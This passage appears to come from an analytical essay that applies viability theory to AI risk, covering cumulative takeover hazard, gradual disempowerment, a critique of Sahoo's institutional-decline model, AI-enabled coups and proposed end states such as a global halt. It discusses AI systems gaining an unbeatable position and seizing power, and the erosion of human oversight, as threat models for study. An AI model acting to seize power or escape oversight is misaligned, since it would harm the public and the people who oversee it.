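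In Doyen and De Lara's example, a controller must keep a marker at −1, 0 or 1. Each period the controller moves it one step left or right, and chance adds a further step in either direction with a probability of 1 per cent each. The marker can leave the set only from 0, where it has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Doyen and De Lara put the chance of staying safe for 40 periods at 67 per cent (0.99⁴⁰), which would be correct if the marker faced this risk in every period. But under their stated rule the controller has to move the marker away from 0 whenever it is there, so the marker faces the risk only about every other period and the chance of staying safe is about 82 per cent. In both calculations, a small risk per period becomes substantial over 40 periods.

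A modeller also has to decide whether the budget ever starts again. Suppose a regulator asks every January for at least an 85 per cent chance of no takeover during the coming year. A constant hazard of 1 per cent a month passes each time, with 89 per cent, so the regulator never sees a point of no return. Yet the chance of reaching the end of ten years without a takeover is 30 per cent, and the chance of reaching 50 years is a quarter of 1 per cent. (Some pacing proposals cap the hazard itself, which limits how fast people spend the budget but not the total.)

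### Staying safe forever

Over an infinite horizon, a constant hazard leaves the kernel empty at any positive β. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states the general condition for existential catastrophes from technology: long-run survival has a positive probability if and only if the cumulative hazard stays finite.

The hazard must fall towards zero, and it must do so fast enough. In each case in the next table, the hazard starts at 1 per cent a month, and t is in years.

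| Path of the hazard | Chance of no takeover in 100 years | Chance of no takeover ever |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Under 0.001% | 0 |
| Divided by 1 + t | 57% | 0 |
| Divided by (1 + t)² | 89% | 89% |
| Halves every year | 84% | 84% |
| Halves every six months | 92% | 92% |

From this starting point, people would have to halve the hazard at least every 7.3 months to meet a 90 per cent requirement forever. An average can mislead, because the expected time until takeover on the second row's path is infinite even though takeover is certain to happen eventually. Growiec and Prettner note the same possibility for human extinction.

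The condition is a problem for a permanent freeze on AI development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, stopping at a level with a positive hazard makes catastrophe certain in the end. Moving faster through the dangerous levels reduces the total hazard, as long as safer levels lie ahead and the total is finite. But they add that if the danger comes from the act of developing new technology, stopping avoids the later dangers.

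*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes both state hazard, which comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and step hazard, which comes from training a stronger one. A pause removes only the step hazard, so risk keeps accumulating, but more slowly. A pause can still reduce the total risk if people use the time to make later AI safer. In an example from Gan, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, while the safety knowledge gained reduces the later total from 1.386 to 0.493. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 per cent. The pause adds little hazard because the first model has a low state hazard. At the final, most dangerous level, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so the first month of a pause there would carry a risk of over 40 per cent.

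What would a world with a positive chance of lasting safety look like? *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, reports that for a bounded, closed safe set, the chance of staying in it forever is zero from every state unless the set contains an absorbing set, a region that the system never leaves. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a related result for systems whose rules stay the same over time. There must be a region that none of the possible random shocks can push the system out of. (A hazard that keeps halving fits this condition if it is a state variable, because the state with zero hazard is such a region, even though the system only approaches it.)

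A modeller who reports a positive chance that no takeover ever happens has therefore assumed that such a region exists, and should say what it represents. It might represent a world in which no AI system can gain lasting power, whatever its goals. Wu, Ong and Xue split the problem into reaching that region safely within a finite time and remaining there, which turns staying safe forever into a problem of reaching a target.

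### What the safe set still accepts

The safe set includes the period after AI systems gain an unbeatable position but before they use it to take over, even if this lasts for months. Only the kernel can exclude the states in this period, and only if the horizon is long enough to include the takeover.

Like the safe set based on correction, this one also accepts a dictatorship run by people whose AI systems obey them.

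A slow decline in human influence, often called gradual disempowerment, is harder to exclude. Suppose people start out making all the important decisions, and their share falls by a tenth every year. It is down to 35 per cent after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty, but no year contains an event that anyone would call a takeover. All these states are in the safe set if people could still take those decisions back. But if that ability also fades, the modeller has to choose the level at which it has become too weak, which requires the scale of human control that this safe set was supposed to avoid.

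## Safe set three: human institutions still govern

A modeller who wants to exclude a slow loss of human influence can define the safe set as the states in which human institutions still govern, meaning that what parliaments, courts, companies and markets do still depends on what people want. This definition rules out some worlds in which no AI system has ever seized power, but the modeller also has to choose a measure of influence and decide whose influence counts.

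### How institutions could stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems also need people in order to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. AI that did most work better and more cheaply than people would remove this need, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

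In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People can buy what they want mainly because they earn wages. If AI does the work instead, companies have less reason to produce what people want.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this has often pushed them to extend schooling and political rights. States that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that live on taxes from AI. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, a check that would disappear if machines replaced them. In culture, ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to die out with those communities, but an ideology that AI systems produce and spread could flourish even if it harmed people.

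Competition drives the process because a company or state that keeps people involved in every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Governments could replace lost wages with benefits, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes. The safe sets for household income and political accountability might therefore each have a large kernel, while the kernel of their intersection is empty.

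Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities, from relative disempowerment, in which they may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people direct all spending today, and the spending they direct grows by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 20 per cent a year. After 20 years they direct 2.7 times as much spending as before, but only 7 per cent of the total. A safe set based on living standards would include this world, but one based on influence would probably exclude it.

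### Would anyone still be in charge?

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that everyone would lose power in this way. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he argues that if AI replaces labour, income will still go to people, because people own the capital. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The leaders of the dominant states and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control to AI. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding power.

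One reply is that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so this defence of the economy relies on the state staying responsive. Ownership also doesn't guarantee influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says that people in such debates tend to expect the state to rescue the economy, culture to rescue the state, and the economy or the state to rescue culture, although all three would need people less at the same time. Kulveit adds that the most capable AI systems will probably come from powerful companies or governments, so solving alignment wouldn't by itself give ordinary citizens systems that represent them.

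The modeller can settle part of this dispute by specifying the safe set. If the safe set requires only that some people govern, Davidson's world of concentrated power is safe. If it requires institutions that answer to most people, that world is unsafe, and his argument doesn't move the point of no return.

Davidson also expects people to have time to understand and respond to a gradual problem. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that speeds up the decline but leaving out feedback that would slow it, such as conflict, protest and organised resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect AI-run security forces to become able to predict and suppress it. A model can represent both views by letting people regain influence when they notice they are losing it, and weakening this response as security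 forces automate. A point of no return exists if the response can become too weak to stop the decline.

### Legal authority and actual influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which people still vote and formally hold sovereignty, but high-level decisions no longer depend on citizens or even politicians. A model can detect this state only if it separates legal authority from influence. Legal authority is the share of decisions that a human institution has the right to change, and influence is how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different.

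Suppose an AI system prepares 100 decisions a year for a parliament that may reject any of them. Its members would want to change ten of them if they understood them. Staff have time to examine 20 decisions, chosen at random, so on average they find two of the ten. They can work out a practical alternative in half of these cases, so the parliament corrects only one of the ten. Hiring more staff would help, but rewriting the constitution wouldn't, because the parliament already has legal authority over all 100 decisions.

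People can have influence without checking everything. Sienicki and Sienicki define meaningful agency as a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They put it on a scale from 0 to 1 but say it is not calibrated. They also distinguish low agency now from permanent loss, which requires that people have no realistic way to restore it. They add that civilisational recovery need not recreate today's institutions.

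### A model of institutional decline

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a model with an explicit date. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Sahoo argues that institutions chase visible crises, neglect prevention and hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow. Their staff then lose the ability to challenge AI recommendations, which leads to further delegation.

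The model calls this ability C, for institutional capacity. D is the share of allocation decisions that institutions delegate to AI without human deliberation. Each year,

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α·1[C unused])

Delegation erodes capacity at rate δ, which Sahoo sets at 8 per cent a year. Disuse erodes it at rate α, set at 9 per cent. The bracket equals 1 in years when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Delegation rises as AI amplifies alarming news and as capacity falls, but the paper doesn't specify the function relating them. It reports that in 15 to 20 years capacity falls below a critical threshold, after which recovery is no longer feasible.

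The paper doesn't give a number for that threshold. Under full delegation, capacity falls each year to 83 per cent of its previous value if disuse occurs every year, and to 92 per cent if there is no disuse. Given these rates, the date depends almost entirely on the unspecified threshold.

| Threshold, as a share of starting capacity | Years to reach it with disuse | Years to reach it without disuse |
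|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 25% | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| 10% | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| 5% | 16.1 | 35.9 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 5 per cent delays the date by more than 12 years with disuse and by almost 28 years without it.

Sahoo gives dates for three sets of rates. One can calculate the thresholds that would produce these dates. The last two columns of the next table assume full delegation from the start.

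| δ and α | Reported years to threshold | Implied threshold with disuse | Implied threshold without disuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | 40–50 | 8–13% | 22–30% |
| 8% and 9% | 15–20 | 2–6% | 19–29% |
| 15% and 15% | 8–12 | 1–6% | 14–27% |

If disuse applies every year, no single threshold fits all three rows. If it never applies, any threshold between about 22 and 27 per cent fits, but then α doesn't affect the result. Other paths of delegation would imply other thresholds, so a reader can't reproduce the dates from the paper.

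Capacity that shrinks by a fixed percentage eventually crosses any positive threshold. Sahoo concludes that the existence of a threshold is robust because capacity crosses it under all three sets of rates, but this test shows only that the decline continues. The claim that recovery becomes infeasible at some level is still an assumption.

### Why the equation has no tipping point

Sahoo states that the system has two stable outcomes, one in which people keep enough capacity to limit delegation and one in which capacity falls to zero. The printed equation cannot produce them. With these rates, the bracket multiplying C is never greater than 1, so capacity can fall or stay the same but can't rise.

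If there is always some delegation, capacity falls towards zero from every starting point. If delegation stops completely and people use their capacity, it stays at its current level. A ministry that loses a tenth of its capacity in a bad year never regains it, so its earlier level wasn't a stable outcome. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, but the equation doesn't contain the term this would need.

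A modeller can still use the equation to define a kernel by choosing a threshold and making delegation a control. If people can stop all delegation and keep their capacity in use, they can hold C constant, so every state in the safe set is in the kernel. The point of no return is then the assumed threshold. If people can't reduce delegation below a tenth, capacity falls by at least 0.8 per cent a year and the kernel for an infinite horizon is empty.

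For two stable outcomes, institutions must be able to rebuild. A simple way to add this is to let experienced staff train newcomers at rate r, and to let delegation rise from zero at full capacity to complete at zero capacity:

C(t+1) = C + rC(1 − C) − δDC, with D = (1 − C)²

Leaving out disuse, the change in capacity each year is

C(1 − C)[r − δ(1 − C)]

Capacity now rises if C is above 1 − r/δ and falls if C is below it. With δ at 8 per cent, the threshold is 75 per cent if r is 2 per cent, 50 per cent if r is 4 per cent and 25 per cent if r is 6 per cent. If r is 8 per cent or more, there is no threshold and capacity recovers from any level above zero. To find the threshold, a modeller therefore needs to know how fast institutions can rebuild, which Sahoo doesn't estimate.

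Like lost skill, capacity can recover even after crossing this threshold if people can hold delegation down. With r at 4 per cent and delegation held at zero, capacity climbs from 10 to 50 per cent in about 55 years. Sahoo accepts that an institution could in theory rebuild, but argues that rational institutions wouldn't pay for it because crisis response and AI compete for the money. In a model of the government that sets the budget, that refusal is a choice, and the government could still fund the rebuilding.

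In another recent model, both sides can gain or lose power. Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state—society interaction*, track the power of the state, L, and of society, S:

dL/dt = L(1 − L − aS)

dS/dt = ρS(1 − S − bL)

Here a measures how strongly society restrains the state, b measures how strongly the state restrains society, and ρ measures how quickly society's power adjusts relative to the state's. Kavadar and colleagues keep a and b below 1, so that every starting point with some power on both sides leads to the same balance. With a = 0.48 and b = 0.55, society's power settles at 0.61.

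Suppose AI helps the state restrain its citizens, which raises b. Society's long-run power falls to 0.18 when b is 0.9, and to 0.02 when b is 0.99. It recovers if people lower b again, so disempowerment can be severe without any tipping point. If a and b are both above 1, however, the same equations have two stable outcomes, one dominated by the state and the other by society. Whether there is a tipping point therefore depends on the values of a and b, which someone would have to measure.

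### What indicators can show

Sahoo's two rates rest on weak evidence. The paper cites an experiment in which people's accuracy at correcting AI decisions fell by 10 to 15 per cent a month, but uses it to support an annual rate of 10 to 15 per cent. A loss of 10 per cent a month compounds to about 72 per cent a year. One source for the disuse rate is a psychology paper, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is unlikely to show how fast institutional memory decays.

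Sahoo also proposes indicators that a government could track. They are more useful than the rates, but each can change for reasons unrelated to capacity.

| Indicator | Why it can mislead | What would make it more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Time people take to decide, relative to AI | The ratio grows if AI gets faster, even if people decide as quickly as before | Compare people's decision time with the time before the decision takes effect |
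| Median tenure of experts in prevention | It falls when an agency hires many new experts | Also test whether the team can do the work without AI |
| Rate of challenges to AI recommendations | It falls both when AI improves and when people give up | Insert known errors and count how many people find and correct |

The rate of challenges shows the problem most clearly. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations a year, 20 of them bad, and staff challenge 15 of the bad ones. Some years later, they challenge only four. If the system now makes five bad recommendations a year, staff catch 80 per cent of them, up from 75 per cent. If it still makes 20, they catch only 20 per cent. The rate of challenges is 4 per cent in both cases, so only a test with known errors can distinguish them.

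Such a test should also record whether the challenges change anything. Sahoo warns that a formal procedure for objections can make AI decisions look legitimate even if almost no objection succeeds.

Two further indicators are whether institutions can coordinate without AI and whether policy drifts away from what people have endorsed. An exercise with AI systems switched off could test coordination. Drift is harder to measure because voters also change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of laws. These figures can measure how much AI does, but a country could delegate many decisions and still be able to change them. Kulveit and colleagues list as open research questions how helpful assistance differs from harmful displacement and where any tipping points lie.

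*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It suggests a link to larger systems, where teams of people and AI might produce work that departs from human values yet still outcompete people working without AI. Measuring this would require data on organisations as well as individual users' conversations.

Sahoo uses the US federal budget as evidence about institutions. Spending classed as prevention fell 39 per cent, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant 2020 dollars. Sahoo describes this as a fall from about 86 to 52 per cent of total federal spending. Those percentages don't fit the actual total, which was about $2.7 trillion in 2007. If $150 billion were 86 per cent of the budget, the whole budget would have been about $175 billion. The percentages may instead be shares of prevention and crisis spending combined, in which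 case crisis spending rose from about $24 billion to $85 billion.

If the classification is sound, the figures show that money moved from prevention to crisis response and didn't move back. They don't show that agencies lost skill or that people lost influence. They also don't show that AI was responsible, since most of the period came before governments could delegate much to it. Spending fell by 2.8 per cent a year, so even if it were a good measure of capacity, the decline would be far slower than the 17 per cent a year in the model's central case with full delegation and disuse.

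### Power in a few hands

An AI-assisted seizure of power can leave the world in both of the other safe sets while ending government by institutions that answer to the public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and AI that could replace them would remove this obstacle. They are especially concerned about AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

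Automation could make a coup much more likely to succeed by reducing the number of people whose cooperation it requires. Suppose a coup fails if any participant refuses to take part, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If the coup needs 100 people, the chance that all of them comply is 0.6 per cent. If it needs only ten, the chance is 60 per cent. Real refusals aren't independent, because people watch what others do, but the number of people a coup needs is still a candidate for a state variable.

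None of the indicators above would reveal this change. Parliament could have experienced staff, challenge AI recommendations often and win most of its disputes until the day of the coup. To capture the danger, a model needs either a hazard rate that rises as the security forces automate or a kernel limited to states from which institutions can keep governing even if leaders try to seize power.

Whether human institutions still govern after a coup depends on which institutions the modeller counts, since a military council is also a human institution. Average influence across the population could also stay the same if a thousand people lost their influence and ten people gained all of it. The safe set therefore needs a condition on how influence is distributed, for example that most adults can take part in removing those who govern them.

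The modeller also has to choose which territory the model covers. A country with no AI industry could keep a healthy democracy while foreign companies and governments made the decisions that shaped its future. This outcome would fall in the safe set if the model included only the country's own institutions.

### Leaving room for reform

A safe set that protects present institutions can be too strict. If a modeller in 1800 had required the existing electorate to keep control, extending the vote to everyone else would have counted as a failure. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that people have some influence over today's institutions, not that those institutions are just. Davidson goes further and argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because such systems might be less selfish and more competent than people.

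The safe set can protect people's ability to change how they are governed rather than particular offices. People could then delegate a decision to AI as long as they could take it back. But a legal right to take it back isn't enough, because someone must then be able to do the work or find a replacement for the system.

Suppose a country lets an AI system set interest rates, and its parliament votes every five years on whether to continue. The last economists who could do the job without AI will retire in year 12, and training their successors takes eight years. Unless training starts by year 4, there will be a period when the country can't do without the system, and parliament's first vote isn't until year 5.

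## Choosing the target set: where the transition should end

Some worlds stay acceptable only because people constantly work to keep them that way. A safe set does not distinguish these from worlds that would stay acceptable with less effort. A modeller who wants the transition to end somewhere more secure has to add a target set, the states the transition is supposed to reach.

### Staying acceptable and arriving

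If a model specifies only a target set, a path through a disaster counts as a success as long as it reaches the target, and if it specifies only a safe set, so does a path that stays safe but makes no progress. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) uses a model of the carbon cycle to show a further problem with paths through a disaster.

If people take little enough carbon from the land, the model eventually recovers from almost any starting point, but some paths first pass through a desert state with hardly any carbon on land. Hellmann and colleagues point out that civilisation would collapse in that state, so the equations would no longer describe what came afterwards. An AI model in which human control disappears for twenty years and then returns has the same weakness, because people may no longer be able to take control back.

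A target should also be a state where it would be safe to stop. Gan's model of an AI company ends at a chosen level of capability, but reaching that level doesn't by itself make anyone safe.

### How much effort a safe state needs

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, sort a model's states by how much people have to do to keep the system in the safe set. A state is a shelter if the system, starting there, stays in the safe set forever on its default path. In the other states of the viability kernel, people have to make some effort, and these states differ in whether that effort can lead to a shelter.

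| Type of state | Stays acceptable without effort | People can keep it acceptable | People can reach a shelter without leaving the safe set | People can reach a shelter at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glade | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lake | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Backwater | No | Yes | No | No |

One of their examples is a fairground ride, a pendulum with an engine that can push it in one direction. The riders get sick if it swings too fast. Hanging straight down is a shelter, since nothing happens if the engine fails. The engine can also hold the pendulum at an angle, which is a glade. The riders would get sick if the engine failed there, but while it works, it can lower them gently to the bottom. Near the top, repeated short bursts keep the pendulum balanced, but every way down is fast enough to make the riders sick, so this is a lake.

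People in a lake face a dilemma. They can stay in acceptable conditions and depend on the engine forever, or go through unacceptable conditions to reach a place where they no longer need it. Kittel and colleagues add that people can postpone this choice indefinitely in some lakes but have a deadline in others.

Heitzig and colleagues illustrate a backwater with an imagined "machine world" in which people control nature down to the smallest detail. They can live well for as long as they maintain this control, but they have changed the ecosystem irreversibly and have no shelter left to go to.

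Shelters are the obvious target set, because people who reach one can stop. Whether a state is past the point of no return then depends heavily on how the model treats the safe set. People in a lake can stay safe, so they are in the kernel, but they can reach a shelter only by leaving the safe set. They are therefore in the capture basin of the shelters only if the modeller lets them leave the safe set on the way. A lake is before the point of no return if the model uses the kernel or a capture basin that allows leaving, and past it if the model uses a capture basin that does not.

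The classification also depends on what counts as effort. A city needs a fire brigade, but few people would say it survives only through constant intervention. Heitzig and colleagues count only large-scale management, such as global policies, as effort. If a modeller includes treaty enforcement in the default path, a world that depends on the treaty can become a shelter by definition, and the model can no longer show what happens when enforcement stops.

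### A climate model with two limits

Kittel and colleagues apply the classification to a small model of the climate and the world economy. It has three state variables: A, the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in gigatonnes (GtC); Y, world output in dollars a year; and S, knowledge of renewable energy, which they measure by past production in gigajoules. With time in years,

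dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (β − θA)Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

E is carbon emissions and R is renewable energy production. Base growth β is 3 per cent a year, and climate damage reduces it by θ = 0.0000857 for each gigatonne of excess carbon. Energy use is proportional to output, and fossil fuels supply a share of 1/(1 + (S/σ)²). The constant σ, 4 trillion gigajoules, is the level of knowledge at which renewables become as cheap as fossil fuels.

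In the safe set, carbon stays below 345 GtC, which corresponds to a concentration of 450 parts per million, and output stays above $40 trillion a year, its level in 2000.

On the default path, the economy has two possible long-run outcomes. If people know enough about renewables, renewables take over, excess carbon falls towards zero and output grows without limit. Otherwise the economy settles into a fossil equilibrium, where climate damage cancels growth (θA = β). Excess carbon is then 0.03/0.0000857, or 350 GtC, and output is $48.4 trillion.

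The fossil equilibrium is only 5 GtC over the limit. Raising the limit by 2 per cent, to 351.9 GtC, would make the equilibrium acceptable. It would stay acceptable without any effort, so it would be a shelter, though a tiny one. The economy approaches this equilibrium in slow oscillations, and the equations imply that if output started more than about 1.1 per cent above its equilibrium level, carbon would exceed even the new limit within about 50 years.

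People in the model have two policies. One halves base growth, and the other taxes fossil fuels or subsidises renewables until the relative cost of renewables has halved. Halving base growth brings carbon in the fossil equilibrium down to 175 GtC, but it also lowers output to $24.2 trillion, far below the floor. It would look like an easy solution if the carbon limit were the only one. The next table gives the fossil equilibrium for the full base growth rate, half that rate, and two rates in between.

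| Base growth per year | Carbon (GtC) | Output (trillion dollars) | Carbon acceptable? | Output acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 350 | 48.4 | No | Yes |
| 2.7% | 315 | 43.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.4% | 280 | 38.7 | Yes | No |
| 1.5% | 175 | 24.2 | Yes | No |

Both limits hold only if base growth is between about 2.5 and 2.96 per cent. A later version of the paper, *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, states in one place that 2.7 per cent meets both limits, which the equations support, and in another that no growth rate does.

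People can hold the economy in this band by switching the growth policy on and off, but they have to do so forever, because at 3 per cent growth the economy drifts back over the carbon limit. The strongest available tax or subsidy is too weak to make renewables competitive from these states. Kittel and colleagues therefore classify them as a backwater.

The backwater exists only because the output floor is fairly low. At the carbon limit, natural processes remove 345/50 = 6.9 GtC a year, and a fossil economy emits that much when its output is $47.7 trillion. If the modeller had set the floor at the 2015 level of $70 trillion, no fossil economy could have stayed within both limits. With the original floor and the slightly higher carbon limit, at least part of the backwater would become a glade, because people there could let growth return slowly to 3 per cent and then stop managing it.

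Kittel and colleagues place the world of about 2015 in the model at 240 GtC, $70 trillion and 0.5 trillion gigajoules of renewable knowledge. They find that this state is in a lake with a deadline. People can respect both limits by restraining growth forever, or they can reach the renewable shelter by pushing the energy transition, which means breaking a limit on the way.

Solving the equations from this starting point gives a rough deadline for the first option. On the default path, carbon passes the limit after about 22 years. If people halve base growth after five years, carbon peaks at about 343 GtC, just under the limit. If they wait six years, it peaks at about 346 GtC, just over the limit. People who rely on this policy alone would therefore need to adopt it at least 16 years or so before the economy would otherwise leave the safe set.

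It is less certain that the second option requires breaking a limit. The authors acknowledge that their classification depends on the resolution of their grid. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019) trained a program to steer models of this kind, and the program learned that the timing of a mix of carbon taxes and renewable subsidies is crucial. According to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, that analysis suggests the world of 2015 is in a glade, in which case people could reach the shelter without breaking either limit and would face no dilemma.

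### Four proposed end states for AI

**An international halt.** In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments would later use it to enforce a global halt on frontier AI, for centuries if necessary. They could lift the halt once people had justified confidence that further development wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

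To maintain a halt, governments have to keep monitoring computing power and stopping violations, and Barnett and Scher warn that better algorithms could let people build dangerous systems with less and less hardware. Suppose such a system takes 100,000 chips today, this number halves every year, and inspectors can find any cluster of 1,000 chips or more. The halt becomes unenforceable after 6.6 years, or after 27 years if the number halves only every four years. Barnett and Scher think algorithmic progress might slow, since new ideas may get harder to find and rogue developers may lack resources.

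They also describe the halt as "not a complete strategy". It is a glade if researchers can solve the technical safety problems while it lasts, and at best a backwater if they can't. If each year the halt has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing and researchers have a 4 per cent chance of finishing, they have about a two-in-three chance of finishing before it collapses. If they have no chance of finishing, a halt with any constant risk of collapse only postpones the danger. A very long halt is also politically risky, because central control of computing power could help an authoritarian government.

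Barnett and Scher also consider a halt without a treaty, in which rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Each state would always have to see what the others were doing and be able to intervene before one of them gained a decisive advantage. They doubt this would be stable.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes **existential security** as a target, which he describes as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in Aird 2020, *What is existential security?*). Existential risks threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. Aird explains that the yearly risk can be above zero if it keeps falling or is extremely low and roughly stable. Any constant yearly risk above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually, so a modeller who uses the stable version has to state a time horizon.

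The definition leaves open whether existential security requires permanent effort. Risk might be low because the dangers have gone or because an institution keeps suppressing them, in which case the institution's chance of failure matters too. An inspectorate with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. A backwater can therefore be existentially secure over the very long run only if people keep making their efforts more reliable or could survive an interruption to them.

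The wiki entry *Existential security* describes this state as the first stage of Ord's strategy, which continues with a long period of reflection and ends with humanity realising its potential.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate society that is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares this to people lost in the wilderness who head for higher ground before they know where to go next. He provisionally suggests that a viatopia might have material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, ways to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments prevail over time.

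The essay doesn't settle how much effort a viatopia would need. MacAskill wants its institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, and a wide variety of futures to remain possible. These aims can conflict, since in one possible future people abolish those institutions. For a viatopia to last, people would have to be free to change almost everything except their ability to change course again. A modeller who doesn't know what a near-best future is like also can't test directly whether a society is on track for one, so the conditions on the list have to serve as the target.

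**Highly capable AI under human control.** AI systems far exceed people in ability but still do what people want, because people supervise and correct them. This world resembles the machine world of Heitzig and colleagues. People must check each new system, and enough of them must keep the skills to do it.

Barnett and Scher give reasons to doubt that this could last. They expect competition to push developers towards systems that work with minimal human oversight, and argue that researchers don't know how to inspect the motivations of such systems. Human control could last only if supervision improved as fast as AI, or if AI stopped improving. If Christiano is right that roughly corrigible systems help people correct them further, this world could be a glade, and the shelter would be a world in which AI systems stay safe without supervision.

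It could also be a lake. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario, which they consider reckless, in which the United States builds superintelligent AI first and uses its advantage to shut down rival projects. Success could end the race, but American leaders might hold unchecked power for a time. If the safe set requires accountable government, the route to the shelter would pass through unacceptable conditions, with no guarantee of getting out.

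| End state | Work that has to continue | What would let people stop |
|---|---|---|
| International halt | Monitoring computing power and stopping violations | A solution to the technical safety problems |
| Existential security | Depends on why the risk is low | Dangers that stay small even if nobody suppresses them |
| Viatopia | Protecting debate and the ability to change course | Institutions that last without special protection |
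| Capable AI under human control | Checking and correcting each new system | AI systems that stay safe without supervision |

### Does a target fix values too early?

Choosing a target set means judging which futures are good, and the people who make this judgement now may be mistaken or unrepresentative. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, argues that abstract definitions often hide moral assumptions, and that the field's "techno-utopian" approach doesn't represent wider human preferences. MacAskill similarly objects to utopias on the grounds that people in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found them obviously wrong.

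Leaving out the target doesn't avoid value judgements, because defining a safe set also requires them. In the climate model, Kittel and colleagues chose the $40 trillion floor for pragmatic reasons, and a $50 trillion floor would have eliminated the backwater.

A modeller can instead define the target by the options it keeps open. Heitzig and colleagues note that this flexibility may be especially important when people are unsure what they will later want or be able to do. Barnett and Scher argue for the Off Switch partly on these grounds, since governments can build it without deciding to use it or agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

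To put this into a model, suppose that different groups want the transition to end in C₁, C₂ or C₃. The target can then be the set of states from which people could still reach any one of the three. With X as the whole state space, so that no safe set restricts the route,

C = Capt(C₁, X) ∩ Capt(C₂, X) ∩ Capt(C₃, X)

The point of no return for keeping all three options open is the date when the first one is lost. If the default path leaves the three capture basins in 2070, 2060 and 2050, the point of no return for C is 2050, because no action can return the path to a basin it has left. Adding a fourth option could make this date earlier but never later.

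The modeller still has to decide which options to include. One group may want to keep the option of unrestricted AI development, while another may want a world in which nobody can ever develop dangerous AI. If the list includes every future that anyone wants, C may be empty. If the modeller instead requires only a minimum number of reachable futures, ten slight variations on a single future could satisfy the requirement.

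People also need time to choose. If they need 20 years of debate, the modeller should require a state in Viab(K ∩ C, 20) rather than just in C. From such a state, people can keep all three options and stay in the safe set for 20 years. If nobody can slow the drift along the default path, the debate has to start by 2030.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks whether a society should ever settle on a final answer about how to live, or should treat every answer as provisional. If it never settles on one, the waystation lasts indefinitely instead of for 20 years, so people have to be able to stay there as they would in any permanent state.

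## Reaching the target before a deadline

People who take too long to reach a target may lose the chance, for example because a rival country gets there first. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies this problem for a company developing frontier AI. The model can show how a limit on danger, a target level of capability and a deadline together determine the last date for action.

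### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

Capability F starts at 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, and the target is F = 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period and measures it in months, t.

The company's computing power K doubles every six months. A share x goes to capability research, a share s to safety research and the rest to customers. Capability and safety knowledge S then grow as follows:

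dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(xK)

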